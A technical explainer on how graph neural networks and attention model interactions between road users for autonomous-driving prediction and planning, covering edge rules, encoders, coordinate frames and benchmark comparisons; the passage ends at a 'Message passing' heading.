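# Graph neural networks and attention for modelling interactions between road users in autonomous driving

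## Why driving software models interactions, and the terms needed

Other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians respond to what a self-driving car does, so the car has to consider their responses when choosing its moves. Its software can use graph neural networks and attention to model how road users affect one another. A graph neural network treats each road user as a node and passes information along the edges between nodes. Attention updates the description of each road user with a weighted combination of the descriptions of all the others, using weights that the network computes from the scene. Much of the research is about when these two methods are worth their added complexity over older, simpler ones. The ego vehicle is the vehicle that the software drives, and an agent is any moving road user in the scene, including the ego vehicle.

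Suppose the ego vehicle is on a slip road that is about to end and must join a full lane. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes this case in terms of whether a driver in that lane proceeds or yields. The ego vehicle can merge in front of a driver who yields, but only behind one who proceeds. Software that always expects others to proceed will let everyone pass, even drivers who are making room, and reach the end of the slip road without merging. Software that always expects them to yield will eventually cause a collision. The positions and speeds of the two cars are not enough to predict what the driver will do, because a cautious driver and an aggressive one may act differently in the same situation.

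*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition from earlier traffic research, under which road users interact when the prospect of both wanting the same piece of road at the same time appears to influence their behaviour. Two drivers on crossing arms of a junction with traffic lights usually don't interact in this sense, because the lights control who goes.

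### Prediction, planning and learned policies

Three kinds of software could handle the merge. A predictor takes the last few seconds of every agent's motion, usually with a map, and outputs where the agents will go next. In the merge, it might predict that the car behind the gap will slow down or hold its speed. A planner outputs a path and a speed profile for the ego vehicle. Liu and colleagues' planner compares 162 candidate trajectories for the merging car, including some that begin a lane change and then abandon it. It looks for the highest reward while keeping the probability of safety above a set bound.

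A learned policy goes from the observed scene to an action, often with no explicit forecast in between. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train one: the software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible over time. Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, give their policy three actions (keep the lane, change left, change right) and this reward:

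$$r = 1 - \frac{|v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{desired}}|}{v_{\text{desired}}} - p$$

Here $v_{\text{ego}}$ is the ego vehicle's speed and $p$ is a penalty of 0.01 for changing lanes. A separate safety module blocks dangerous lane changes. The formula doesn't include other vehicles, so the policy has to learn from experience that they matter, because a slow car ahead reduces its reward. Such a system can still include some prediction. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) trains a policy that makes a small forecast of its own by keeping a running estimate of how cooperative the other drivers are.

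Most modular systems run perception, prediction, planning and control in that order, which *INTERACT* (2026) calls inherently reactive. The predictor finishes before the ego vehicle has a plan, so its forecast cannot include anyone's response to the plan. At the slip road, the forecast may show every car holding its speed and no gap opening, so the planner waits. The other drivers then have no reason to make room, and the forecast comes true. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi et al., 2026) contrasts it with the behaviour of human drivers, who inch forward and watch whether the car behind gives way.

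One remedy is to compute a separate forecast for each plan the ego vehicle might follow. Mustafa and colleagues warn that a planner built this way may become too aggressive, because its forecasts show other drivers adapting to whatever it does. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), most existing systems still work in sequence, planning the ego vehicle's path from forecasts that don't take that path into account.

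### What an encoder has to handle

A learned predictor and a learned policy both begin with an encoder, the part of the network that turns the observed scene into vectors. Encoding traffic is difficult partly because the number of agents changes from moment to moment, while an ordinary network layer takes an input of fixed size. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, 46% of scenes have more than 32 agents and 11% have more than 64.

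Order is a subtler difficulty. Software has to store the agents in some sequence, but the sequence means nothing on the road, and a decision should not change because car 3 and car 7 have swapped places in memory. This property is permutation invariance. Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, write it for a driving policy $\pi$, where $s_0$ is the state of the ego vehicle and $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the states of the others:

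$$\pi(\cdot \mid s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N) = \pi(\cdot \mid s_0, s_{\tau(1)}, \dots, s_{\tau(N)}) \quad \text{for every reordering } \tau$$

Training examples alone cannot ensure permutation invariance, because fourteen other vehicles can be listed in about 87 billion orders. Leurent and Mercat therefore want the architecture to guarantee it. A predictor that outputs one forecast per agent needs a related property, permutation equivariance, which means that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way.

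Agents also influence each other, sometimes without involving the ego vehicle. The driver behind the gap may be braking because of a lorry ahead, and an encoder that relates each vehicle only to the ego vehicle can lead to the braking being misclassified as yielding to the ego vehicle.

The simplest encoder input is a fixed-length list. Leurent and Mercat describe each vehicle by its position, its velocity along two axes, and the cosine and sine of its heading. For an ordinary network, they allow 14 other vehicles, fill empty rows with zeros and add a flag that marks which rows contain real vehicles. The list is compact and exact, but it is sensitive to order and has no room for vehicles beyond its limit. Huegle and colleagues illustrate a case in which a list of the two nearest cars omits the third and fourth, both within sensor range, so the policy picks the wrong lane. Assigning slots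 by lane (such as the cars ahead and behind on the left) gives every position in the list a meaning, but a car one lane further out is still left out.

A grid encoder draws the scene as a top-down image and processes it with a convolutional network, the standard type for images. A vehicle's position in the input matches its position on the road, so the vehicles need no order, and the encoder can handle any number of them within the frame. However, the grid is large and imprecise. Leurent and Mercat test a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each two metres square, with seven numbers per cell. This takes 7,168 numbers to represent a scene that their list holds in 105. Two metres is coarse for judging whether a car fits into a gap, and halving the side of a cell quadruples the number of cells. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that converting a scene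 to pixels can lose some of its topology, meaning how its parts connect.

A pooled-set encoder keeps the exact numbers and drops the order. It passes each agent $x$ through the same small network $\phi$, adds up the results and passes the total through a second network $\rho$:

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big)$$

The sum doesn't depend on the order of its elements, and it has the same length for three cars or thirty. Taking the maximum or the average instead also works. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved in *Deep Sets* that every permutation-invariant function can be written in this sum form, for suitable $\phi$ and $\rho$, when the elements come from a countable collection. For real-valued elements such as positions and speeds, they proved it only for sets of a fixed size and conjectured that it also holds when the size varies.

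Pooling therefore need not lose information in theory, but in practice it makes relations between agents hard to recover. If one car is 10 metres ahead at 5 m/s and another is 30 metres ahead at 15 m/s, the gap between them is growing. If their speeds are swapped, the gap is closing fast. When $\phi$ only copies position and speed, the totals are 40 metres and 20 m/s in both scenes, so no $\rho$ can tell them apart. If $\phi$ also outputs position times speed, that total is 500 in the first scene and 300 in the second, which distinguishes them. The theorem guarantees that a good enough $\phi$ exists in the cases it covers, but not that training will find one. Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019) moved on from their own pooled-set design because it leaves $\rho$ to infer the relations between vehicles, as they explain in *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning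 in Autonomous Driving*.

Graph layers represent the relations between road users explicitly. The designer builds an interaction graph, whose nodes are agents (and sometimes pieces of map) and whose edges mark who may influence whom. In each layer, every node collects messages from its neighbours and updates its own vector. Leaving out an edge introduces an inductive bias, which is an assumption built into the model's structure, such as that only nearby vehicles matter. This assumption may reduce the computation and data needed, but it may also exclude a relevant vehicle.

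Self-attention makes no such selection in advance. Every element takes a weighted average over all elements, with weights that the network computes from their contents. Ego-attention is a variant that needs less computation because only the ego vehicle's vector collects information from the others. Self-attention behaves much like a graph layer with computed weights on a complete graph, in which every pair of nodes has an edge. Published comparisons often change the input features or the training along with the encoder, so differences in their results may not be due to the encoder alone.

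### Separate futures and joint futures

The merging car, A, may enter the gap or wait, and the car behind the gap, B, may slow down or hold its speed. In this example, each option has a 50% chance. The choices are linked, because B slows down if A enters and holds its speed if A waits. *Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a similar example.

Marginal prediction forecasts each agent's future separately. If $s_i$ is the future of agent $i$, it treats the probability of a whole scene as the product $p(s_1)\,p(s_2)\cdots p(s_n)$. For A and B, both separate forecasts are sensible, but their product gives a probability of one half times one half, or one quarter, to A going in while B holds its speed, which causes a crash. It gives another quarter to A waiting while B slows down unnecessarily. Joint prediction estimates $p(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n)$ as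 a whole, so it can put half the probability on each of the two combinations that make sense.

Ettinger and colleagues note that marginal predictors, which output a separate forecast for each agent, still model interactions, because each forecast draws on the past motion of neighbouring agents. However, these predictors don't link the agents' futures, so a model with an elaborate graph or attention encoder can still forecast collisions that drivers would have avoided. Waymo's prediction challenges cover both marginal and joint prediction. As *MotionLM* (2023) describes, the marginal task requires six trajectories for each target agent, and the joint task requires six joint trajectories for a labelled pair of interacting agents.

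### Scores and tests

The usual scores measure distance in metres between a predicted path and the path the agent really took. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over the forecast, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at its last moment. With $\hat{y}_t$ the predicted position at step $t$, $y_t$ the real one and $T$ the last step:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T \rVert$$

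Because several futures are plausible, a predictor normally outputs $K$ forecasts, and minADE and minFDE measure the error of only the best one. This avoids penalizing a model for including a reasonable future that did not happen, but it overstates how useful the forecasts are to a planner, which has to act without knowing which forecast is best. Conventions also differ between papers. Shi and colleagues choose the best forecast by its endpoint even when computing minADE, while Ettinger and colleagues choose it by average distance. Weng and colleagues write plain "ADE" for the best of 20.

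With more than one agent, the score depends on whether the error is averaged over agents before or after the best future is picked. Suppose A went in and B slowed. A model predicts two futures: in one, A goes in and B holds its speed, and in the other, A waits and B slows. Each wrong path is off by 10 metres on average. Marginal minADE picks the best future for each agent separately, taking A's path from the first and B's from the second, so the error is zero. Joint minADE averages over the agents in each future before picking the best one, so the error is 5 metres. Weng and colleagues found that on pedestrian data the joint error was often about twice the marginal one.

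All of these scores come from open-loop testing, which compares the software's outputs with recorded driving. If the software would have inched forward where the human driver waited, the recorded car behind the gap still carries on as before, so the test can't show whether it would have yielded. In closed-loop testing, the system drives in a simulator, where its actions affect what happens next and its errors can build up. The result then depends on how the simulated drivers behave. Those at the junction that Leurent and Mercat simulate are more dependable than real drivers. Each vehicle projects its neighbours three seconds ahead at constant velocity, and if that projection ends in a collision, the vehicle without priority brakes.

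The same few datasets and simulators recur throughout this research. Forecasts on them cover different lengths of time, so an error in metres on one is hard to compare with an error on another.

- Argoverse has two editions: 324,000 scenarios of 5 seconds in the original and 250,000 of 11 seconds, from six US cities, in the successor that Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, introduced.
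- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds 574 hours of traffic by Waymo's count, and Waymo's *Motion* page specifies one second of history and eight seconds to predict.
- INTERACTION concentrates on merges, roundabouts and intersections in several countries, with what *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019) calls adversarial and cooperative driving.
- nuScenes has 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, sampled twice a second where Argoverse 2 has ten samples.
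- rounD contains drone recordings from German roundabouts, which Krajewski and colleagues published in 2020 and for which Tactics2D's *rounD (LevelX)* supplies maps.
- SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator, which Huegle and colleagues use for lane changes on a circular motorway.
- highway-env is a simulator for high-level driving decisions, to which Leurent and Mercat added a four-way intersection.
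- nuPlan is a closed-loop benchmark for machine-learned planners, which *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025) cites in its work on attention-based prediction models.

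## Turning a traffic scene into a graph

A graph layer passes information only along edges, so the person who builds the graph decides in advance which road users can affect a forecast. They choose what becomes a node, which pairs of nodes get an edge, what information each edge carries and which coordinates to use.

Suppose the ego vehicle is on a ramp, about to merge onto a motorway. Measured along the motorway, car A is 25 metres ahead of it in the lane it is joining, car B is 15 metres behind, and truck C is 60 metres ahead and braking. A will soon have to slow down for C, and the gap between A and B will shrink just as the ego vehicle tries to enter it. Because C's braking affects the merge, a useful graph needs a path from C to the ego vehicle.

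### Nodes and their features

The smallest graph has one node per agent, and each node holds a summary of that agent's recent track. *FJMP* (Rowe, Ethier and colleagues, 2022) takes the agent's velocity, heading, type and change of position at each time step and compresses them into one vector with a recurrent network. The merge then has four nodes. The drawback is that each track is compressed before the nodes exchange any information. If B always brakes half a second after A, both summaries have to preserve the timing for a later layer to detect the pattern.

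Other designs use one node per agent per time step. *GRIP++* (2019) links each object to itself in the next frame, forming a chain of edges along its path. *A Comparative Study of Graph Neural Network Layer Selection for Interaction Modelling* (Daoud and El-Darieby, 2026) does the same for a roundabout in the rounD recordings, with five frames covering one second. At that rate, the merge has 20 nodes and 16 edges through time, before counting any edges between vehicles. This design preserves timing, but the graph has five times as many nodes as one with a single node per vehicle.

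Pieces of road can be nodes too. *GoRela* (Cui, Casas and colleagues, 2022) cuts each lane's centreline into pieces about 3 metres long in towns and 10 metres on motorways. Each node stores its piece's length, width, curvature, speed limit and type of boundary. As in the earlier predictor LaneGCN, edges connect each piece to the pieces before, after, left and right of it. Extra edges skip up to five pieces along the lane so that information travels further per layer. Crosswalks are nodes as well. A "conflict" edge joins any two nodes less than 2.5 metres apart that belong to different map elements, such as two lanes that cross.

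This adds many nodes. At 3-metre spacing, one kilometre of a single lane needs over 300. But the road rarely changes, so Cui and colleagues process the map in advance and store the result. A traffic light can be a node of its own or a feature of the lane it controls. Either way, its colour changes, so the software has to add the current colour while the car is driving.

### Which pairs get an edge

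The most common rule connects agents that are closer than some threshold. With a threshold of 30 metres, the merge has two edges, ego–A and ego–B. A and C are 35 metres apart, so C has no edges, and information about its braking cannot reach the ego vehicle however many graph layers the model has.

A leader-and-follower rule connects each vehicle to the vehicles directly ahead and behind in its own lane and, in this example, the adjacent lane. Information about C's braking then reaches A after one layer and the ego vehicle after two.

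| Edge rule | Edges in the merge | Layers needed for C to affect the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance under 30 m | ego–A, ego–B | No number is enough |
| Leader and follower, with adjacent lane | C–A, A–B, ego–A, ego–B | 2 |
| Complete graph | All six pairs | 1 |

A 50-metre threshold would give the same four edges as the leader-and-follower rule. But drivers leave larger gaps at higher speeds, so a threshold that works in slow traffic can fail on a fast road. Published values vary widely. Daoud and El-Darieby use 30 metres at their roundabout. Cui and colleagues use 100 metres, which would make the merge a complete graph. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) uses 150 metres, with at most ten neighbours per agent.

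*EdgeVTP* (2026) also caps the number of neighbours, to keep the running time predictable on embedded hardware. In dense traffic, such a cap can remove a useful edge. With a cap of two, A keeps its edges to the ego vehicle and C, but it would lose both if two motorcycles were within 20 metres of it.

A complete graph leaves out no pair of agents, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, reaching 2,016 for 64 agents. A complete graph can also make predictions less accurate. Diehl, Brunner and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks for Modelling Traffic Participant Interaction*, trained the same network with four sets of edges on recordings of a stretch of the I-80 with a merge, taken from the American motorway dataset NGSIM. The mean error over five seconds was 2.68 metres with no edges between vehicles and 2.70 with an edge only to the vehicle ahead. Edges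 to as many as eight surrounding vehicles reduced it to 1.93. With all pairs connected, it was 2.41, and the network ran about 50 times slower. The complete graph had three training runs and the others ten, but the differences are much larger than the variation between runs.

These gains depend on the traffic. The highD dataset contains drone recordings of German motorways in which only about 5% of cars change lanes. On this dataset, the best graph network had an error of 0.47 metres and a network that ignored other vehicles had an error of 0.45 metres, a difference well within the variation between runs. Even on NGSIM, the network without interactions was a weak baseline, because assuming constant velocity gave a lower error (2.58 metres against 2.78).

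Distance and lane position describe only the current scene, so they can miss a conflict that is about to happen at a junction. A crossing-path rule connects two agents if their future paths pass through the same place within a short time of each other. It can connect two cars approaching a junction from different roads, which a leader-and-follower rule misses. Future paths are unknown while driving, so a classifier trained on recordings with known outcomes has to predict the edges from past motion. A hypothetical-crossing rule also connects agents whose paths would have crossed if one had not held back, such as a car and a pedestrian waiting at the kerb for it to pass.

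The last option is to let the network learn the edges. *Joint Interaction and Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving using Graph Neural Networks* (2019) compares a model trained on labelled edge types, such as "yielding" and "going", with one that learns its own types without labels. The second model learned similar categories, although it separated following from yielding. In simple simulated scenes with two road users, overriding the edge type in the trained models changed which road user they predicted would yield, so a wrong edge can reverse a forecast.

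### What an edge carries

An edge with no features shows only that two agents may affect each other. Diehl and colleagues added the relative position of the two vehicles to each edge. Removing it raised their mean error from 1.92 to 2.40 metres, so the network lost nearly two thirds of the improvement it had gained from edges.

Position alone doesn't show whether a gap is closing. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) connects vehicles in the same or adjacent lanes within 100 metres, and its edges carry spacing, closing speed and time to collision. If A drives at 25 m/s and C has slowed to 15 m/s, A would close the 35-metre gap in 3.5 seconds. If both drive at 25 m/s, the gap isn't closing, and the model sets time to collision to a fixed maximum. A network could work out closing speed from the two velocities, but supplying it directly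 leaves less to learn.

Edges can also have a direction and a type. Cui and colleagues use separate weights for each type, so the model computes a message from a lane to a car differently from a message between two cars. This makes the model more expressive but adds parameters.

### Coordinate frames

Positions must be given in some frame of reference. One choice is a separate frame for each agent whose future the model predicts, with that agent at the origin and its heading along one axis. The same manoeuvre then produces the same numbers wherever it happens. However, the model must encode the scene separately for each of these agents, which means 64 encodings for 64 agents.

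A shared frame, usually centred on the ego vehicle, needs only one encoding, but the coordinates depend on where the ego vehicle is pointing. Cui and colleagues give the example of a U-turn, where the other traffic may be ordinary but the network has rarely seen it from such an angle. *SceneMotion* (2024) adds that forecasts usually start from each agent's own position, so a network with a shared frame also has to learn to convert from that frame to each agent's.

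Relative encoding avoids both problems by describing each pair of elements by their position and heading relative to each other. Let element $i$ have centre $c_i$ and heading $h_i$, and likewise for $j$. With $v = c_i - c_j$, the description of $i$ from the point of view of $j$ is

$$r_{i \to j} = [\sin\alpha,\ \cos\alpha,\ \sin\beta,\ \cos\beta,\ \lVert v \rVert]$$

where $\alpha$ is the difference between the two headings and $\beta$ is the angle between $v$ and the heading of $j$. *SIMPL* (2024) uses five numbers of this kind. Cui and colleagues replace the distance with sine and cosine waves of several frequencies, which keeps the values within fixed bounds.

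Suppose the four vehicles in the merge all point the same way and the sideways distance between lanes is negligible. Relative to the ego vehicle, A's vector is $[0, 1, 0, 1, 25]$ and B's is $[0, 1, 0, -1, 15]$, where the $-1$ means that B is behind. If the whole motorway turned by 90 degrees, A's coordinates on a map would change from $(25, 0)$ to $(0, 25)$, but these two vectors would stay the same.

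On the Argoverse 2 validation set, GoRela had a minFDE of 0.96 metres, against 1.24 for SceneTransformer, an attention model with a shared coordinate frame. The two models also produce trajectories differently, so the gap can't be attributed to relative encoding alone.

Relative encoding needs a vector for every pair, so its cost grows with the square of the number of elements. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling*, add that the extra pairwise terms rule out the fastest standard code for attention. Their model, DriveGATr, gets the geometry from ordinary dot products instead. Part of the method is an identity for the squared distance between positions $q$ and $k$ (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero):

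$$-\lVert k - q \rVert^2 = (1,\ \lVert q \rVert^2,\ q_x,\ q_y) \cdot (-\lVert k \rVert^2,\ -1,\ 2k_x,\ 2k_y)$$

For A at 25 metres and C at 60, the right-hand side is $-3600 - 625 + 3000 = -1225$, which is $-35^2$. The software computes four numbers for each vehicle once, and the dot product that attention already computes then gives the distance. Attention still compares every pair, but the software no longer has to build and store a separate description of each pair. On Waymo data, Xu and colleagues report traffic simulation comparable to the best existing models, with a better trade-off between quality and computation.

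With enough data, a large network might learn that a rotated scene is the same scene, which would make it unnecessary to build this symmetry into the model. Xu and colleagues accept that the advantage of building it in shrinks with scale, but they estimate that it would take far more data than any public driving dataset contains for the advantage to disappear.

### Splitting a joint forecast along the graph

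So far the edges have only carried information about what agents have already done. FJMP also uses them to decide the order in which to predict what agents will do next. Each edge runs from an influencer, the agent who reaches a shared place first, to a reactor. If the arrows never form a loop, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, and Rowe and colleagues split the joint forecast as follows:

$$P(Y \mid X, M) = \prod_{n} P\big(Y_n \mid Y_{\text{pa}(n)}, X, M\big)$$

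Here $Y_n$ is the future of agent $n$, $Y_{\text{pa}(n)}$ is the futures of the agents with arrows into $n$, $X$ is everyone's past and $M$ is the map. Suppose the ego vehicle merges between A and B, and the arrows are C→A, A→ego, A→B and ego→B. Then

$$P = P(C)\; P(A \mid C)\; P(\text{ego} \mid A)\; P(B \mid A, \text{ego})$$

The model predicts the truck first, then A given the truck's predicted braking, then the ego vehicle, then B. At each step it predicts only one vehicle given others. Combining six separate forecasts for each of the four vehicles would instead produce 1,296 scenes to compare.

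To get the arrows, Rowe and colleagues check the recorded futures for places that two agents both occupy within 2.5 seconds of each other on INTERACTION, or 6 seconds on Argoverse 2. Over 95% of pairs share no such place. A classifier then learns to predict from the past whether a pair will interact and which agent will go first. It labels about 94% of the interacting pairs correctly on INTERACTION and about 85% on Argoverse 2. If the predicted arrows form a loop, the software removes the least probable arrow.

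Rowe and colleagues compared this with a version that had the same encoder and training settings but predicted all agents at once. The graph version lowered joint minFDE from 1.995 to 1.963 metres on all the Argoverse 2 agents they scored, and from 3.302 to 3.204 metres on interacting agents alone. These small gains depended on two training aids, an extra task of predicting the future from the encoder's output and the use of the influencers' true futures as input during training. Without them, the graph version scored 2.004 metres on all scored agents, no better than the simpler model.

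On INTERACTION, a sparse graph was almost as accurate as a denser one. A strict rule that linked 4.5% of pairs gave a minFDE of 0.626 metres and a looser one that linked 18% gave 0.623, while predicting everyone at once without a graph gave 0.643. The sparser graph took 0.038 seconds per scene instead of 0.062, though the model with no graph needed only 0.010. Both graphs were built from the recorded future, so the model had advance information about who would go first. On Argoverse 2, training and testing with graphs built this way improved minFDE from 1.963 to 1.888. Some of that improvement probably comes from better edges and some from information about the future leaking into the input.

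Predicting in order also has weaknesses. A wrong forecast for an influencer distorts every forecast that depends on it, as Rowe and colleagues show in two examples. A long queue is slow to process because the model has to forecast each car before the one behind it.

### One model with seven sets of edges

Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober (2025), in *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions*, tested edge rules by keeping one model and changing its graph. The model splits the joint forecast as FJMP does. Each conditional forecast comes from a normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into trajectories through reversible steps and can therefore also calculate how probable a given trajectory is. The encoder uses the same graph, so a change of edges affects both how the model reads the past and how it splits the future. The variants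 were:

- **Independent:** no edges between agents.
- **Freely learned:** a small network chooses the edges, guided only by how well the final forecasts fit the data.
- **Distance:** an edge joins agents within a threshold $\epsilon$ and points towards the one that has the other more directly in front of it. Its weight is $(\epsilon - d)/\epsilon$ at distance $d$. With a 30-metre threshold, the merge would have an edge from A to the ego vehicle with a weight of 1/6, and one from the ego vehicle to B with a weight of 1/2.
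- **Crossing:** the agent who reaches a shared place first influences the other.
- **Hypothetical crossing:** the software speeds up slow or waiting agents along their recorded paths and checks whether they would have met another agent. The direction still depends on who really got there first.
- **Flipped crossing and flipped hypothetical crossing:** the same edges with every arrow reversed. Probability theory allows this, because $P(A \mid B)P(B)$ and $P(B \mid A)P(A)$ are equal.

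Mészáros and colleagues trained every variant with five random seeds on Argoverse, INTERACTION, nuScenes and rounD. For rounD, they trained on two of the three locations and tested on the third. The table gives joint minADE in metres for the best of six forecasts, as a mean and standard deviation over the seeds.

| Edges | Argoverse | INTERACTION | nuScenes | rounD, location 0 | rounD, location 1 | rounD, location 2 |
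|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.21 ± 0.05 | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 4.43 ± 0.11 | 6.33 ± 0.43 | 3.59 ± 0.23 | 3.37 ± 0.13 |
| Freely learned | 4.48 ± 4.56 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 5.48 ± 2.16 | 7.23 ± 2.54 | 4.30 ± 1.96 | 3.44 ± 0.34 |
| Distance | 5.74 ± 7.06 | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 5.79 ± 2.92 | 5.91 ± 0.23 | 3.30 ± 0.23 | 3.41 ± 0.11 |
| Crossing | 2.21 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.11 | 4.31 ± 0.10 | 5.89 ± 0.46 | 3.48 ± 0.15 | 3.55 ± 0.21 |
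| Hypothetical crossing | 2.18 ± 0.02 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 4.28 ± 0.09 | 5.67 ± 0.30 | 3.54 ± 0.24 | 3.56 ± 0.13 |
| Flipped crossing | 2.23 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.13 | 4.28 ± 0.12 | 6.47 ± 0.47 | 3.48 ± 0.29 | 3.55 ± 0.28 |
| Flipped hypothetical crossing | 2.24 ± 0.05 | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 4.31 ± 0.10 | 6.16 ± 0.27 | 3.60 ± 0.21 | 3.40 ± 0.11 |

No rule was best everywhere, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. Having no edges at all gave the lowest average error on rounD location 2 and on INTERACTION, a dataset chosen for its interactions. Reversing the direction of the edges changed little, except on rounD location 0, where it increased the error by about half a metre. This is compatible with the 2019 experiment in which changing an edge type reversed who yielded, because that experiment altered the edges of a model that had already been trained, while here the model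 learned with reversed edges from the start.

The freely learned edges appear to do very badly on Argoverse, but the spread across runs is as large as the average error. Four runs at 2.20 metres and one at 13.6 would produce exactly the reported figures. This is a guess, because Mészáros and colleagues report only means and spreads. But the distance rule, which involves no learned graph, has results that would similarly fit four runs at 2.21 metres and one at 19.9. The poor results on Argoverse may therefore be due more to training occasionally collapsing than to the learned edges usually being bad.

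The runs for location 0 had only 971 training cases, while each of the others had more than 11,000. Hypothetical crossing did best there and free learning did worst, which fits the idea that a sensible rule can make up for missing data. But the test location changed along with the amount of data, so the comparison can't separate their effects. When the models were scored by the probability they gave to what really happened, the independent variant was clearly the best at location 0, even though its trajectories were less accurate than those of hypothetical crossing. On nuScenes, it was the worst by that measure and the crossing rule was the best.

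These results show only that learned edges can be unreliable when the forecasting loss is their sole guide. The crossing variants also learn their edges, but they use a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict them from past motion. Attention models, which learn interactions without any edge rule, also did well in the same study. On nuScenes, AutoBots and ADAPT scored 3.43 and 3.54 metres, ahead of every variant in the table. This doesn't prove that attention is better, because those models differ in much else, including what they optimize. Mészáros and colleagues list further limits: their edges don't change during the forecast, all types of agent follow the same rule, and the graph ignores traffic laws.

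### Graphs that adapt to the traffic

If no fixed rule works everywhere, the graph could change with the traffic. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, build a small-world network, in which most links are local but any node can reach any other in a few steps. Each agent $i$ chooses the set of neighbours $N$ that minimizes this cost:

$$J(i) = a \sum_{j \in N} d(i,j)^p + b \sum_{w \notin N} \min_{j \in N} d(w,j)$$

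The first sum adds a penalty for each direct link, which is larger for longer links. The second adds a penalty for every agent left out, based on its distance from the nearest chosen neighbour. In the merge example, with $a$, $b$ and $p$ all equal to 1, choosing A and B for the ego vehicle adds 25 + 15 for the links and 35 for leaving out C, for a total of 75. Choosing all three gives 100, and so does choosing A alone. For A, the lowest total comes from choosing the ego vehicle and C. Information about the braking therefore reaches the ego vehicle through A, as it does under the leader-and-follower rule, but this method needs no lane information.

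Searching for the best sets is slow, so SWIFT does it only in training, where a network learns to reproduce the result. Another part of the model estimates whether traffic is free-flowing, dense and unstable, or congested, and adjusts $a$, $b$ and the threshold for keeping an edge. In a search over nuScenes scenes, the best threshold was 0.6 to 0.7 in free flow and 0.3 to 0.4 in dense, unstable traffic, where the effects of one driver's braking can spread far and more edges are useful. In congestion, the best settings favoured local links.

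SWIFT has a minADE of 1.15 metres on nuScenes, counting the best of five forecasts, against 1.24 for the best earlier model in the comparison. The two models differ in far more than their graphs, so the tests that remove parts of SWIFT are more informative. With 60% of the training data, the error was 1.35 metres with neither the small-world graph nor the traffic estimate, 1.27 with the graph alone and 1.23 with both. Under heavy noise in the observed tracks, the two parts together cut the error from 1.61 to 1.31 metres. Wang and colleagues don't report the same test on full, clean data, so it is unclear how much the graph reduces the error when data are plentiful.

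### How a bad graph shows

If an edge is missing, the model forecasts an agent's motion as if the other agent were not there. In one of SWIFT's examples, a car is waiting at an intersection behind two others while a car further ahead has begun to accelerate. A version of the model that linked agents only by similarity gave the distant car too little weight and predicted a much shorter path than the waiting car took. In the merge, the 30-metre rule would make A's predicted path too long, because the model would expect A to keep its speed. A simple check is to delete C from the input. If the other agents' forecasts don't change, C's braking has no influence on them.

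An edge rule tuned to one type of road can perform well on average and fail elsewhere. A 30-metre cutoff may suit a slow roundabout, but it excludes a more distant truck that matters in a merge. Datasets can hide this failure. By Wang and colleagues' count, 90% of NGSIM samples are free-flowing traffic, while 63% of scenes in MoCAD, a set of urban and campus recordings, are congested. A threshold chosen on either dataset mostly fits one kind of traffic, and the problem appears only when researchers report errors separately by road type and traffic density.

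A dropped track removes a node and all its edges. If the tracker loses A for a moment, the leader-and-follower rule makes C the ego vehicle's new leader, with what looks like 60 metres of empty road between them. A 50-metre rule would leave the ego vehicle connected only to B. In both cases the forecasts jump from one frame to the next. FJMP has this problem because it includes only agents whose current position is known. Test scores may not reveal the problem. Daoud and El-Darieby predict only for nodes with a complete past and future, which are 62.5% of the total, so their scores leave out interrupted tracks. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* describes randomly dropping edges during training, with a probability of 25%. This may make a model less dependent on any single edge, but losing a whole vehicle is a harder test.

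Edges can flicker even when tracking is perfect, for example when a car's distance varies between 29 and 31 metres and the graph only connects road users within 30 metres of each other. *Direction-Aware Kinematics-Conditioned Graph Hypernetwork for Human Trajectory Prediction* (2026) addresses this by scoring the strength of each pair's interaction from their distance, approach rate, alignment of motion and time to closest approach. It adds an edge when the score rises above one threshold and removes it only when the score falls below a lower one.

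## Graph layers and self-attention, worked through on one scene

The four-vehicle merge is small enough to work through by hand how a network computes with the graph. Suppose each vehicle's vector holds a single number, its acceleration in m/s². Truck C is braking, so its number is −4, while the ego vehicle, A and B all have 0. The leader-and-follower rule gives the edges C–A, A–B, ego–A and ego–B. A layer helps with the merge if it brings information about C's braking into the ego vehicle's vector.

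### Message passing

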